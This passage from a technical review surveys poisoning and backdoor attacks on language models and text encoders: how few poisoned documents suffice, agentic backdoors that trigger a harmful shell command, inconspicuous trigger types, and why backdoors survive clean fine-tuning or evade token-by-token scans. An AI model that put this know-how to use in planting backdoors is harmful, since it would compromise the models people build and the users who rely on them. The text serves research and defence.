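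In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect after SFT and DPO. One made the model produce gibberish in response to a trigger, another made it repeat its prompt, and the third biased its comparisons of products or facts. The fourth, a trigger meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, did not measurably persist. The gibberish attack persisted even when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned.

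The number of poisoned documents, however, may matter more than their share of the training text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted a backdoor that makes a model output gibberish in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. At every size, the attack worked with 250 poisoned documents but not with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens.

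That count applies to models tested straight after pretraining. In a separate experiment, a backdoor switched a model's output from English to German, and further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether either backdoor survives SFT or DPO.

The next question is how much planted text gets into a corpus at all. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated this for public comments on web pages:

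0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

The first factor is the share of crawled pages with comments, the second is the share of simulated comments that survived text extraction, and the third is the share of the remaining pages that passed the quality filters. At 0.13%, getting 250 documents into a corpus would take roughly 190,000 attempts. The estimate depends on one developer's filters, and it may understate the effect of spam protection because Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live websites.

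### Persistence in agents

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more specific behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained agents to carry out tasks by running commands on a computer, and the poisoned text tied a trigger to one harmful command. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then applied clean SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

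The largest agent issued the command for 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path in the user's request, and for 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string in other material that the agent read. Models trained without poison never issued the command. A prompt counts as a success if the command appears at least once in 32 attempts, so these percentages are much higher than the chance per attempt. For example, a 1% chance per attempt gives a 1 − 0.99³² = 28% chance of at least one success in 32 independent attempts.

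With the rare string and 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the tokens, the success rate was 1.4%. With 20 times as much poisoned data, it was 0.8%. Hu and colleagues trained only one model with each amount and attribute the lower rate with more poison to noise, so the experiment is weak evidence about very small amounts. It also doesn't contradict the finding that 250 documents are enough, which concerned a simpler behaviour and was measured before any later training.

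The two 2026 studies report opposite effects of model size. With the file-path trigger, the success rate after all training rose from 13.1% in the smallest agent to 51.9% and 92.7% in the larger ones. Graf and colleagues poisoned models to prefer one company's products over another's and found that larger models kept less of the bias after SFT. With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, SFT reduced the shift in preference from 18.6 to 7.4 percentage points in a model with 65 million parameters and from 19.0 to 2.6 in one with 1.3 billion. The results may differ because the preference has no trigger, so ordinary conversations can alter it more easily than they can alter a response to a specific string. The models also differed in size range and training data, and nobody appears to have tested both behaviours in the same models.

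### Why encoders may behave differently

Published tests in which an attacker controls only part of a BERT-type encoder's training corpus are hard to find. Results on generative models are not a substitute, because a generative model answers through the same next-token prediction that the poisoned documents trained. A user who builds a classifier on an encoder discards the word-prediction layer and trains a new head. Poisoned text can affect that classifier only by changing the encoder's pooled vector, and a document can't contain an output vector or a label for a task the user hasn't chosen yet.

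BadPre shows that wrong answers in the masked-word exercise can damage the pooled vector enough to matter. But Chen and colleagues could change the answers without changing the sentences, which an attacker who only posts text cannot do. In normal training, the program hides words at random, and the hidden words are the answers. The attacker would therefore have to put wrong words into the text itself, where they would also garble the context.

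Graf and colleagues found that when a language model rewrites web text for use as training data, gibberish poison disappears, but about two-thirds of planted claims in natural prose survive. Natural prose is harder to use in an attack on an encoder, however, because its words fit their context, so the masked words the encoder learns to predict are sensible ones.

The amount of poisoned text required is also uncertain. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which would be roughly 0.01% of BERT's original training text. That is a much larger share than in the big generative models, but masked-word training predicts only about 15% of the tokens in each pass, whereas next-token training predicts nearly all of them. The smaller original BERT, with 110 million parameters, is also well below the size range in which researchers found that the required number of documents stays nearly constant.

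Masked diffusion models, which generate text by filling in hidden tokens, are a closer comparison. *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tests an attack that alters only the training examples, between 0.1% and 2.5% of them. The training resembles BERT's, but each poisoned example contains the exact text that the attacker wants the model to produce, and the finished model still generates text. By contrast, an encoder's backdoor has to work through a classification head that the encoder's user trains from scratch.

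## What can serve as a trigger in text

Any feature of a text can be a trigger if the encoder detects it reliably across many texts. Most of the attacks described so far use rare words or letter strings, which are easy for an encoder to detect but also for a person to spot. Researchers have since tried features that readers are less likely to notice.

| Trigger | What the model can detect | What a reader would notice | Is the meaning preserved? | Attacked so far |
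|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered or invisible characters | an unknown or unusual token | a typo, or nothing if the characters are invisible | usually | mainly task classifiers |
| Rare words and letter strings | a token that ordinary texts hardly ever contain | a word that doesn't belong | mostly | encoders and task classifiers |
| Ordinary words and names | a familiar token, or too many copies of it | little from one copy, more from several | depends on the word | encoders and task classifiers |
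| Sentence structure | an uncommon tense or clause pattern | stilted grammar | roughly | encoders and task classifiers |
| Style | the vocabulary and phrasing of, say, the Bible | a change of tone | often not | mainly task classifiers |
| Traces of machine-generated text | a generator's typical choice of words | little in a good rewrite, a change of subject in a poor continuation | mostly | encoders and task classifiers |

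The last column matters because a trigger that works against a task classifier may not work against an encoder. Poisoning a classifier's labelled examples directly trains it to detect even a faint feature, whereas an encoder's backdoor must also still work after the user's own training.

### Measuring a trigger by E and S

The insertion counts in the comparison with RIPPLES are averages of a measure that Shen and colleagues call effectiveness, or E: the fewest copies that move a text into the trigger's class. They calculate it only for texts that the classifier would otherwise put in a different class. Their stealthiness value, S, compares the characters the attacker adds with those in the original text:

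S = E × (characters in the trigger) / (characters in the text)

Low values are better for the attacker in both cases, so a high "stealthiness" value means a conspicuous trigger.

Suppose a nine-letter trigger leads to "positive", and a negative review has 300 characters. The classifier still outputs "negative" with one copy of the trigger but outputs "positive" with two, so E is 2 and S is 2 × 9 / 300 = 0.06, or 6%. A 45-character negative review needs only one copy, so E is 1 and S is 9 / 45 = 0.2, or 20%. The trigger is much less conspicuous in the long review, even though more copies are needed.

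The attack success rate (ASR) for these two reviews rises from 50% to 100% when the tester inserts two copies of the trigger per review instead of one, although the trigger and the classifier are the same. Using a fixed number of copies can therefore make a working trigger look useless on long texts or a weak one look perfect on short texts. The original RIPPLES tests used more triggers in datasets with longer texts, so their ASRs aren't directly comparable either.

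Datasets can also rank differently on E and S. The fixed-vector attack had an E of 6.17 on Lingspam and 1.00 on SST-2, so Lingspam looks much harder to attack by that measure. The attack's S was lower on Lingspam, at 0.9% compared with 2.5% on SST-2, because the Lingspam emails are about 38 times as long.

E is undefined for a text that never changes class, however many copies of the trigger the tester adds, so an average E is hard to interpret without the share of such texts. Neither measure suits a trigger that is a style or a sentence structure, because a tester cannot insert it more than once. For these triggers, researchers rewrite each text once and report the ASR.

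### Misspelled and invisible characters

*BadNL* (Chen, Salem and colleagues, 2021) compared triggers made from characters, words and sentences. Its experiments poisoned the labelled training data for sentiment classifiers, including a fine-tuned BERT-large, and for a translation model. None planted a backdoor in a general-purpose encoder.

A misspelling is a simple character trigger. If the misspelled word isn't in the tokeniser's vocabulary, the tokeniser replaces it with an "unknown word" token, and the classifier learns to associate that token with the attacker's class. A reader sees a typo, which is usually harmless but can change the meaning, as when "not" becomes "knot".

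A second version adds zero-width characters, so the text looks the same on a web page. With the trigger at the end of the text, the ASR was 99.9% on IMDb, 99.3% on Amazon and 100% on SST-5. Accuracy on clean text dropped by 0.1 points on IMDb and Amazon and rose by 1.5 points on SST-5. The trigger fails if the tokeniser strips these characters before splitting the text, because the model then receives the original text.

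Chen and colleagues also asked ten crowd workers to compare 700 pairs of original and altered texts. The workers rated invisible characters best at preserving meaning. Character triggers scored worst on an automatic measure that compares sentence embeddings, perhaps because the embedding model could not interpret the altered words. Automatic similarity scores are therefore a poor substitute for human readers here.

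### Words, names and titles

To compare trigger types, Shen and colleagues poisoned five copies of BERT, each with nine triggers of one type. They fine-tuned each copy on Amazon reviews and on tweets labelled for abuse. The table gives the averages over the nine triggers.

| Trigger type | E, Amazon | S, Amazon | E, Twitter | S, Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual words | 2.40 | 7.5% | 1.88 | 17.3% |
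| Short letter strings | 2.15 | 2.3% | 1.98 | 5.9% |
| Names of scientists and mathematicians | 2.01 | 4.3% | 1.39 | 8.1% |
| Book titles | 1.90 | 9.1% | 1.63 | 19.1% |
| Emoticons | 3.08 | 7.1% | 2.83 | 17.0% |

The encoder learned all five types of trigger, and the average E varied less between types than E did between individual triggers. On Amazon, for example, E ranged from 1.07 to 3.17 among the letter strings alone. The type has more effect on how noticeable a trigger is to a reader. A name looks more natural than a letter string, while a book title makes a tweet almost a fifth longer.

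Triggers with a meaning tended to do about equally well on the Amazon and Twitter tasks, but some letter strings did not. One such string needed 3.09 copies on Amazon and 1.00 on Twitter. Shen and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning affects meaningless strings differently from one task to the next. The pattern is tentative because there was only one encoder per type.

Common words can keep their backdoor through fine-tuning, although embedding surgery relies on rare words because fine-tuning hardly changes them. Shen and colleagues tested nine words that appeared between 128 and 40,124 times in the 8,000 reviews they used for fine-tuning. The most frequent word, "the", needed the fewest copies to activate the backdoor (1.72 on average), while the rarest, "useful", needed 3.46. There was no steady trend in between, and the classifier's accuracy on clean reviews was still 94.20%.

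The word "the" can be a trigger even though the reviews contained it about five times each on average. Shen and colleagues found that a few copies have no effect, but above a certain number the encoder outputs the target vector. They had added five copies to every poisoned passage, so the encoder probably learned to react to an unusually large number of them. An ordinary review with many copies might therefore set off the backdoor by accident.

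The user's task mattered more than word frequency. In sentiment classification, "great" needed 8.40 copies and "bad" needed 14.8, while three neutral words needed between 2.13 and 4.28. Learning to judge sentiment presumably changes how the encoder treats the most common sentiment words. Less frequent ones needed fewer copies, with 3.20 for "best" and 2.58 for "disappointed". Sentiment words are also poor triggers because adding "bad" to a favourable review changes what the review says, so a new label isn't necessarily an error.

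Each of these experiments planted nine words in a single encoder and tied each word to a different vector. This weakens the comparisons, because Shen's own tests suggest that the vector affects E more than the trigger does. The low value for "the" may be partly due to its vector. The values for "great" and "bad" are more convincing because they are so large and have a plausible cause.

The same caution applies to trigger length. Shen and colleagues tested nine words that BERT's tokeniser splits into one to nine tokens, and found no clear relation between the number of tokens and E. On Amazon, a four-token word did best (E = 1.00) and a five-token word did worst (E = 2.25). Phrases and sentences can therefore work as triggers too. But longer triggers are more visible. The nine-token word needed 2.90 copies in a tweet, which added 48% to the text.

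Common words were harder to use as triggers in the BadNL attacks on task classifiers. If the clean training texts contain the trigger word with their correct labels, the classifier gets contradictory examples and may treat clean texts as triggered. To make the word less conspicuous, Chen and colleagues also varied it from text to text. They mixed the vector of a fixed hidden word with that of a word a language model predicted for the insertion point, then inserted a real word whose vector was close to the mixture.

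With equal weights, this trigger had an attack success rate (ASR) of 96.5% at the start of IMDb reviews. When the word was chosen only for how well it fitted the context, the ASR fell to 50.3%. Such a word has nothing in common with the words chosen for other texts, so the classifier has little to learn from it.

### Repeated triggers

The number of copies of the trigger in each poisoned passage had a much larger effect than the choice of trigger word. Shen and colleagues poisoned five encoders with the same nine triggers and changed only the number of copies.

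| Copies per poisoned passage | Average E after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.23 |
| 3 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 1.77 |
| 7 | 4.98 |
| 9 | 10.09 |

Their explanation is that an encoder trained on many copies of the trigger learns to respond only to many copies. This makes sense because the losses specify the output for texts with zero or nine copies, but not for texts with one or two. The small difference between one copy and three comes mostly from a single emoticon, so it isn't evidence that three is better.

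Shen's other experiments used five copies, so their E values probably understate how strong the attack can be. A tester who inserts a suspected trigger only once could miss a backdoor that needs ten copies.

In *Delayed Backdoor Attacks*, Ding, Yang and colleagues (2026) attach a small module that counts triggers across many inputs instead of within one text. Below a threshold, the model answers normally. Above it, the module pushes the class scores towards the attacker's class. They aim to make everyday words usable as triggers, since these words would have no effect during testing. But their experiments on four text-classification datasets used rare words, so they don't demonstrate that advantage.

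This attack differs from one that uses a fixed target vector because it changes the model's structure and acts on the class scores. Loading only the weights into a standard copy of the architecture should leave out the counting module.

### Sentence structure and style

A trigger can also be a grammatical pattern, such as a verb tense. In one BadNL attack, Chen and colleagues changed verbs to the future perfect continuous, so that "manages" became "will have been managing". The attack success rate was 97.3% on Amazon and nearly 100% on IMDb and SST-5, and accuracy on clean text fell by less than two points. A reader would notice the odd tense, and the change preserves the meaning only roughly because it shifts the event in time.

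Less conspicuous structures worked less well where ordinary texts already used them often. With the present perfect, both the ASR and accuracy fell by about ten points on IMDb, where 44% of reviews contain that tense. On SST-5, where 5.3% do, the ASR fell by half a point. Similarly, the passive voice had an ASR of 99.8% on SST-5 and 94.1% on IMDb, where it is more common. Rare structures are easier for the classifier to learn, but readers are also more likely to notice them.

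*SynGhost* (2024) extends this idea to encoders by tying sentence structures to output vectors. The trigger is the structure of the whole sentence, so there is no inserted word for a user to find and delete.

With a style trigger, the attacker rewrites the text in a recognisable manner, such as that of the Bible. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT as an Attack Tool*, compared style and structure triggers on BERT classifiers trained on poisoned data. Structure triggers had an attack success rate of 97.59% on the short SST-2 sentences but no more than 58.20% on three datasets of longer reviews. Style triggers reached about 95% on Amazon and Yelp, 62.68% on SST-2 and 20.56% on IMDb. They attribute the failures on long reviews to the rewriting models, which had been trained on single sentences.

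Models that rewrite text in another style can also destroy its meaning. One rewrite of a complaint about a piece of jewellery contained the sentence "This is not the work of the LORD". Li and colleagues had GPT-3.5 judge the rewrites, and it rated fewer than 3% as keeping the original sentiment. The judge seems to have been unreliable, because it also rated only 41% of SST-2 texts as keeping their sentiment after one fixed sentence was inserted.

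If the rewriting changes a text's sentiment, the classifier's new prediction may be correct. *Backdoor NLP Models via AI-Generated Text* (Du, Ju et al., 2024) raises this objection to sentence-level triggers in general, citing the unified evaluation by Cui's team. A fair test would run the same rewritten texts through a clean classifier and report how many it classifies differently from the originals.

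### Rewriting by a generative model

In BGMAttack, proposed by Li and colleagues, the trigger is ChatGPT's typical choice of words, rather than a word, structure or style that the attacker chooses. The attacker asks ChatGPT to rewrite some of the training reviews while keeping their sentiment and approximate length, then relabels them with the target class. A classifier trained on the mixture of original and rewritten reviews learns to recognise ChatGPT's wording. The attack poisons a task classifier's training data, so the attacker needs labelled examples of the task.

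The table gives the results for BERT. The third column shows the ASR after three more passes of training on clean data, and the last shows how often GPT-3.5 judged that the rewriting had kept the sentiment.

| Dataset | ASR | ASR after clean training | Sentiment kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 90.24% | 56.14% | 95.83% |
| Amazon | 99.36% | 92.81% | 88.24% |
| Yelp | 99.46% | 96.54% | 78.05% |
| IMDb | 99.48% | 87.97% | 82.74% |

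The abstract gives an average ASR of 97.35%, but these four figures average 97.14%, the figure in the main text. The attack was weakest on SST-2, where it also cut clean accuracy from 91.87% to 86.44%. A short sentence contains few of ChatGPT's own word choices, so the classifier has fewer cues to use. On Amazon, by contrast, poisoning 1% of the data was enough for an ASR of 92.35%.

A reader would probably see nothing wrong with the rewritten reviews, which contain fewer grammatical errors than the originals. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that they relied mainly on automatic measures and that there has been no independent human evaluation yet.

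The classifier seems to learn something narrower than "written by a machine". Li and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite text as either a linguistic expert or a young schoolchild would. A backdoor trained on the expert-style rewrites had an ASR of 90.24% on expert-style text but 31.49% on child-style text. One trained on the child-style rewrites had an ASR of 86.64% on child-style text and 52.08% on expert-style text. Even the lower rates are high enough to suggest that reviews honest customers had polished with ChatGPT could trigger a backdoor.

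### Generated continuations as encoder triggers

Du and colleagues used machine-generated text to attack the encoder itself. They adapted GPT-2, an early text generator, into six versions. Each continues a text in a way that a toxicity classifier associates with a different category, such as remarks about women, remarks about Muslims or general abuse.

The attacker then poisons BERT much as in Shen's attack, with the six versions of GPT-2 taking over the role of six trigger words.

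After fine-tuning, the attack success rate was 97.78% on SST-2 and 96.23% on AGNews, and clean accuracy was within 0.3 points of an unpoisoned BERT's. The rare-word attacks by Shen's team and UOR did slightly better in the same test, scoring between 96.96% and 100%, but the generated text is more fluent. On SST-2, the continuations lowered the text's perplexity by 253, whereas the rare words in Shen's method raised it by about 113. In a plot of the AGNews results, the six kinds of continuation reached the regions of only three of the four classes, so the attacker could not target every class.

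Paraphrases failed as encoder triggers. Du and colleagues suggest that the paraphrases were too similar to the original texts, so the encoder ignored the differences after fine-tuning. The same paraphrasing model worked against task classifiers, but it needed about 40% poisoned data, compared with 5% for continuations. Li's rewrites needed far less poisoned data, perhaps because Li instructed ChatGPT to change the wording substantially. The amount of rewriting may therefore matter more than whether the result counts as a paraphrase.

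A continuation leaves the original text intact but adds as many as 60 tokens, which can be easier to notice than you would expect from their perplexity. In one example, praise for a charming film is followed directly by a sentence about African-American history. Such a change of subject is likely to puzzle a reader even when the added sentence is fluent.

The six versions also differ in subject, so the encoder may be detecting what the continuations are about instead of traces of GPT-2. Du and colleagues did not separate these explanations, but testing human-written sentences on the same subjects would. If those sentences also activated the backdoor, the classifier could mislabel ordinary texts that mention one of these groups, and clean accuracy on SST-2 and AGNews might not reveal these errors.

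## What changes inside the encoder, and what survives fine-tuning

An encoder needs different weights from a clean one to respond to any of these triggers. Where the weights differ affects how easily a defender can replace them and how much fine-tuning will change them.

### Exchanging layers between a clean and a poisoned encoder

Embedding poisoning changes only one row of BERT's table of input embeddings. Attacks with a fixed target vector retrain the whole model, so the backdoor could be in that table or in the twelve transformer layers. Shen and colleagues ran an experiment to find out which.

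They swapped the embedding tables of a clean BERT and one they had poisoned with nine triggers. This produced two hybrids, one with a clean table and poisoned layers and the other with a poisoned table and clean layers. They ran 200 clean and 200 triggered texts through all four models and measured the cosine similarity between the outputs.

| Hybrid | Texts | Similarity to the poisoned BERT | Similarity to the clean BERT |
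|---|---|---|---|
| Clean table, poisoned layers | clean | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Clean table, poisoned layers | triggered | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Poisoned table, clean layers | clean | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Poisoned table, clean layers | triggered | −0.02 | 0.97 |

On triggered texts, the hybrid with poisoned layers matched the poisoned BERT, and the hybrid with clean layers behaved like the clean one. The poisoned layers are therefore enough to produce the backdoor, and the poisoned table alone has almost no effect. A clean BERT already gives every token its own vector, so the layers can learn to recognise a trigger without any change to the table.

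Replacing the word vectors removes embedding poisoning, but it would leave this backdoor in place. Shen and colleagues exchanged all twelve layers together, so their test doesn't show which layers matter most.

### Attention to the trigger

Shen and colleagues next examined self-attention, because information about the trigger can reach [CLS] only through it. They inserted a two-letter trigger, which BERT's tokeniser splits into two tokens, into the sentence "I love the movie". Each layer computes several sets of attention weights in parallel, which the researchers combined into one map per layer.

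In the clean model, [CLS] mostly attended to itself in layers 1 to 4 and favoured no particular token in layers 5 to 12. In the poisoned model, [CLS] attended strongly to the trigger's first token in layers 7 to 12. In the last layer, it also attended fairly strongly to "I", which is not part of the trigger.

[CLS] attended little to the trigger's second token, but the first token attended to the second in layers 1 to 3. Inserting the first token alone never activated the backdoor, regardless of the number of copies. The lower layers therefore seem to combine the two tokens into a signal at the first token's position, which [CLS] picks up in the upper layers. When the trigger was a book title that splits into four tokens, the layer 11 vectors of all four tokens were unusually similar to each other and to the [CLS] vector. The clean model showed no such similarity.

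Attention maps can't establish Shen and colleagues' conclusion that manipulated attention is the leading cause of the attack's success, because the maps show only attention weights. A weight sets how much of a token's transformed vector gets mixed into another token's vector, so the size of the contribution also depends on the transformed vector's length. A token with a weight of 0.6 and a transformed vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.06, while a token with a weight of only 0.1 and a transformed vector of length 5 contributes one of length 0.5.

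By layer 7, the vector at the trigger's position also contains information from the rest of the sentence, so attention to that position isn't purely attention to the trigger. The poisoning may also have changed the small network that transforms each vector after the attention step. The trigger's information can reach [CLS] only through attention, but the change that makes the backdoor work could be in what the vectors contain rather than in the attention weights.

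Blocking attention from [CLS] to the trigger tokens in layers 7 to 12 would directly test whether the high attention weights in those layers are necessary for the backdoor. If the output still moved to the target vector, they would not be. Copying the poisoned model's attention weights into the clean model would test whether they are sufficient. Shen and colleagues report neither test. Their experiment with the missing second token provides causal evidence, but only that the backdoor needs both tokens.

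### Why clean fine-tuning can miss the backdoor

A simple classifier shows why training on clean texts may leave a backdoor alone. Suppose it computes

score = w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂

where x₁ measures how favourable the words in a review are, and x₂ is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. During training, the gradient for each weight is the classifier's error multiplied by that weight's input. On a clean review, x₂ is 0, so the gradient for w₂ is also 0. If the attacker has set w₂ to −5, it will still be −5 after a million clean reviews.

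The trigger's row in BERT's embedding table works much like w₂, because clean texts don't use it. But clean and triggered texts pass through the same transformer layers, so every fine-tuning step can slightly change the response to the trigger. These small changes can add up and weaken the backdoor, a loss of earlier learning that researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

The trigger doesn't have to be rare for the backdoor to survive, as Shen's experiment with "the" showed.

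### More data and more training

Shen and colleagues measured how much fine-tuning it takes to remove the backdoor. They fine-tuned an encoder backdoored with nine triggers on 1,000 to 512,000 Amazon reviews, doubling the number each time, and recorded E, the number of copies of each trigger needed to change the classifier's answer.

For most triggers, E stayed about the same when the encoder was fine-tuned on few reviews and began to rise at 128,000, by which point some triggers were already very weak. Fine-tuning on 512,000 reviews neutralised the attack.

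Most of Shen and colleagues' other experiments used only 8,000 fine-tuning examples, so the low E values reported for this attack apply to users with fairly little data. They consider this realistic because most of the classification datasets they found on Hugging Face have fewer than 100,000 examples. But companies can also label their own data, and a large email provider could train a spam filter on millions of messages. The risk is therefore probably greater for users with small datasets.

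The 128,000 and 512,000 figures also come from one encoder and one task, and results for individual triggers were erratic. With 8,000 reviews, a book title needed nearly twice as many copies as an emoticon, but with 16,000, the emoticon needed far more than the title. Shen and colleagues suggest that different samples of reviews change the weights in different ways. Testing one trigger after one fine-tuning run may therefore be misleading.

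Training longer on the same reviews had less effect. Over 25 epochs, or passes through the data, E rose for most triggers at first and then levelled off. Accuracy on clean reviews stayed between 94% and 95% from the first epoch onward. If this test used the usual 8,000 reviews, the model processed 200,000 reviews, counting repeats, without severely forgetting the triggers.

The likely reason is that a classifier makes few errors on reviews it has already learned, so further passes hardly change its weights. New reviews keep producing errors, which change the weights more. Cui's team reached a similar conclusion about dataset size. Adding examples would probably weaken a possible backdoor more than adding epochs.

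The amount of poisoning data also matters. Shen and colleagues varied the numbers of clean and triggered texts separately between 10,000 and 80,000, repeated each poisoning ten times, and measured the average E after fine-tuning. The backdoor was strongest with 50,000 to 60,000 triggered texts and 50,000 to 70,000 clean ones, and relatively weak when both numbers were low or both were high.

They attribute these differences to the ratio of clean to triggered texts. But the results differed between 10,000, 50,000 and 80,000 of each, where the ratio is the same, so it can't be the whole explanation. The total amount of poisoning data also seems to matter, although they don't explain why too much of it would weaken the backdoor.

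### Layerwise weight poisoning

Forgetting may also depend on which layers contain the backdoor. According to *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2021), fine-tuning changes the upper layers more than the lower ones, because the lower layers capture general features of language and the upper layers adapt to the task. An attack that calculates its loss only from the last layer's output also changes mainly the upper layers, where fine-tuning can overwrite the backdoor. Li, Song and colleagues therefore calculate the loss at every layer.

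Like RIPPLES, this attack targets a known task and needs labelled texts. Let H_i be the [CLS] vector after layer i for a clean text, and Ĥ_i the vector for a text with the trigger. The same classification head, F, reads the vectors from every layer. The attacker minimises

L = Σ_i [ L_P(F(Ĥ_i), target class) + L_FT(F(H_i), true class) ]

The paper's formula swaps H_i and Ĥ_i. This appears to be a misprint, since the printed version contradicts the paper's description of the attack and would train the model to misclassify clean texts.

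If a three-layer encoder processes a triggered text, the head might give the target class a probability of 10% at the first two layers and 90% at the last. A loss calculated only from the last layer would be −ln 0.9 = 0.11, which leaves little for training to correct. The layerwise loss adds the losses from all three layers, giving 2.30 + 2.30 + 0.11 = 4.71, so training continues to change the lower layers until they respond to the trigger too.

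In a second version, the trigger is a pair of tokens, and the backdoor should activate only if both are present. Li and colleagues add a loss term that trains the model to give the true class when a text contains just one of them. A defender who tests each of BERT's 30,000 tokens separately would then find nothing unusual, and testing every pair would take about 450 million tests.

The next table gives the ASR (%) on texts outside the target class, with one trigger per text. The victim fine-tuned for three epochs, at a learning rate of 0.0001 for sentiment and 0.00005 for spam. RIPPLe is the version without embedding surgery.

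| Victim's dataset | Attacker's dataset | No backdoor | BadNet | RIPPLe | Layerwise | Layerwise, two-token trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | SST-2 | 8.9 | 12.0 | 18.0 | 56.5 | 54.5 |
| SST-2 | IMDb | 8.9 | 14.4 | 16.0 | 51.0 | 42.0 |
| IMDb | SST-2 | 8.6 | 11.0 | 11.5 | 15.0 | 13.8 |
| IMDb | IMDb | 8.6 | 17.7 | 24.5 | 44.0 | 39.0 |
| Lingspam | Lingspam | 0.7 | 82.1 | 85.2 | 81.2 | 91.2 |
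| Lingspam | Enron | 0.7 | 44.2 | 36.2 | 79.2 | 92.0 |
| Enron | Lingspam | 0.4 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 32.2 |
| Enron | Enron | 0.4 | 33.6 | 20.4 | 48.4 | 72.4 |

Layerwise poisoning usually survived fine-tuning better than the other attacks, but its advantage on sentiment would be smaller at ordinary learning rates. Li and colleagues give 0.00002 to 0.00005 as the normal range for BERT, and they used twice the upper limit. On SST-2, all three methods worked at 0.00002, and the attack success rates of BadNet and RIPPLe fell below 50% only at 0.00007.

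This attack, too, worked poorly on long texts. When the attacker used SST-2 and the victim used IMDb, the attack success rate was 15.0%, compared with 8.6% without a backdoor. With ten triggers per review, the rate rose to 55.7%, compared with 37.0% for BadNet and 17.5% for RIPPLe.

The two-token trigger did slightly worse than the single token on sentiment but better on spam, which surprised Li and colleagues. They suggest, but did not test, that the model has to learn a connection between the two tokens and that fine-tuning does not easily erase it.

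The attack also lowered accuracy on some tasks, which a user might notice. When attacker and victim used the same dataset, accuracy with the single-token trigger fell from 92.5% to 89.5% on SST-2 and from 93.5% to 88.6% on IMDb. In spam detection, the F1 score stayed within one point of the clean model's.

To find out where the backdoor survived fine-tuning, Li and colleagues applied the classification head to the [CLS] vector from each layer of the fine-tuned model. The trigger still led to the target class in the lower layers, but its effect faded in the top few. They also compared the [CLS] vectors of a sentence containing the trigger and the same sentence with a different meaningless token in its place. In the lower layers, the two vectors differed with layerwise poisoning but were similar with RIPPLe.

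Both results fit the idea that fine-tuning mainly affects the upper layers. But they describe the vectors and predictions the layers produce, so they are only indirect evidence of how much the weights changed.

Shen's attack has no separate loss for the lower layers, yet its backdoor also usually survives fine-tuning on 8,000 examples. The attack calculates its loss from the last layer's output, and its most visible attention pattern is in layers 7 to 12. The backdoor may survive because the attack moves the [CLS] vector so far that modest changes in the upper layers don't move it back. A backdoor's location still matters for defences that reset layers, since resetting only the upper layers could leave a layerwise backdoor in place.

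### An attack on code encoders

Encoders such as CodeBERT turn computer code into vectors, and developers fine-tune them for software engineering tasks. Earlier backdoor attacks on these models poisoned the fine-tuning data, for instance by adding dead code, which doesn't affect what a program does. *Training on Clean Data but Getting Backdoored Models!*, a paper for the software engineering conference ICSE 2026, describes an attack that instead poisons the encoder before release and assumes that users fine-tune it on clean data.

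The experiments covered three pretrained models and three tasks. The highest average attack success rate was 91.62%, and the models' performance on normal inputs fell by 1.26%. The 91.62% figure doesn't indicate how well the attack works in less favourable settings, but it is recent evidence that a backdoor in an encoder can survive clean fine-tuning, this time with code instead of ordinary language.

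The paper also reports that popular defences raised no alarm when inputs contained a trigger.

Code may also give an attacker more freedom than ordinary text, because even a long piece of dead code doesn't change a program's behaviour. A programmer reading the code could still notice the addition.

### Effects on tasks the attacker did not target

A backdoor for one task can affect classifiers for other tasks, as with the sentiment trigger that made a classifier label nearly all triggered encyclopedia entries as "animal". In *The Ripple Effect*, Zhang and colleagues measured how common this is, using BERT, BART, GPT-2 and T5. For each backdoor, they replaced the first word with the trigger in 1% of the training examples, relabelled those examples and trained the whole model. They then froze the model and added a new head.

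To measure the side effects, they compared the classes that triggered and clean texts received, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ_k p_k · ln(p_k / q_k)

Here p_k is the share of triggered texts in class k, and q_k is the share of clean texts in that class. If the trigger doesn't change these shares, D is zero. In one test with OPT-1.3B, a larger language model, the new classifier split clean tweets evenly between "disaster" and "no disaster" but put 98.8% of triggered tweets in one class. This gives

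D = 0.988 · ln(0.988 / 0.5) + 0.012 · ln(0.012 / 0.5) ≈ 0.63

The maximum value of D for two equally common classes is ln 2, or about 0.69. D can be higher with more classes, so values from different tasks aren't directly comparable.

For BERT, backdoors aimed at four news topics had these effects on a classifier that sorts encyclopedia entries into 14 classes:

| Attacker's news topic | Class of most triggered entries | Share of triggered entries |
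|---|---|---|
| Business | company | 100% |
| Sports | athlete | 99.99% |
| World | office holder | 99.94% |
| Science and technology | animal | 98.87% |

Zhang and colleagues see a connection in meaning for business and sports but not for the other two topics, so they rule out similar meaning as the root cause. However, world news is often about politicians, so the third result may also reflect similar meaning. A vector that represents sports news may also lie near texts about athletes, which would let an attacker guess some effects on related tasks, but the link between technology and animals shows that such guesses would be unreliable.

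Even a backdoor without a target class can send triggered texts to a single class. Zhang and colleagues trained a news classifier to assign random wrong topics to triggered texts, which reduced its accuracy on them to 2.1%. With a new head for film reviews, the model put 99.3% of triggered reviews in one class, compared with 51.8% of clean reviews. The effect was smaller on the grammatical acceptability task, where the share in one class rose from 37.5% of clean texts to 68.6% of triggered ones.

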